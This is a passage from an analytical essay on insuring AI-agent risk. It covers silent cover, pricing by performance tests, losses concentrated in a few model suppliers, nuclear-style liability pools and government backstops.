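Insurers could bring better evidence than individual victims because they can compare thousands of customers. Claims data might show, for example, that users of one product suffer three times as many attacks as others. Woods warns that this would not prove the vendor responsible for two-thirds of its customers' losses, because companies that choose the product may differ in other ways. He also doubts that insurers will reliably improve how vendors build software, since they would need to understand the risk well and have enough market power to make demands. He works part-time for a cyber insurer, so his caution about insurers is more persuasive than his case for giving them priority.

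Insurance for AI is at an earlier stage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have never priced this "silent" cover, and some have begun to exclude AI losses. A few sell policies written specifically for AI, but the terms vary widely. Underwriters may also be too confident in their customers. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

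An insurer can't wait for years of claims data before setting prices, because the tasks that agents can complete are doubling in length about every four months. Trout and colleagues would base prices on performance tests and red-teaming, as some cyber insurers use simulated attacks. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, is a good precedent. An insurer could offer the hospital agent's developer a lower premium for a verified dose limit, staged releases and continuous monitoring. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in this plan. The plan also depends on tests that predict real accidents, and a developer could train its model to do well on the insurer's tests without making it safer.

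### Losses beyond any insurance

Insurers are least willing to cover the largest losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one fault could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers usually manage risk by covering many people who won't all have accidents at once, which doesn't work when customers depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier. A hospital's policy would then leave out much of the risk the hospital can't control.

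Making developers strictly liable for these losses could also lead insurers to suddenly withdraw cover, as Woods notes they have already done for pollution. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers reacted the same way.

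If the developer had $5 billion of insurance and $20 billion of its own, victims of that disaster would recover a quarter of their losses, and the developer could not pay the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers might insure one another through a jointly owned company, sell bonds whose buyers lose money after a disaster, or rely on a government guarantee.

American nuclear power plants are insured in layers. Each reactor site has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. AI developers in a similar pool would have a reason to inspect their rivals' sandboxes and test results, although they would be reluctant to share trade secrets.

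Sixteen billion dollars would still fall far short of covering a $100 billion loss. If the government promised to cover the rest for free, developers would have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. The government could instead charge each developer a fee based on how well it contains and tests its models, but officials would then have to judge those tests and decide which models were too dangerous to cover.
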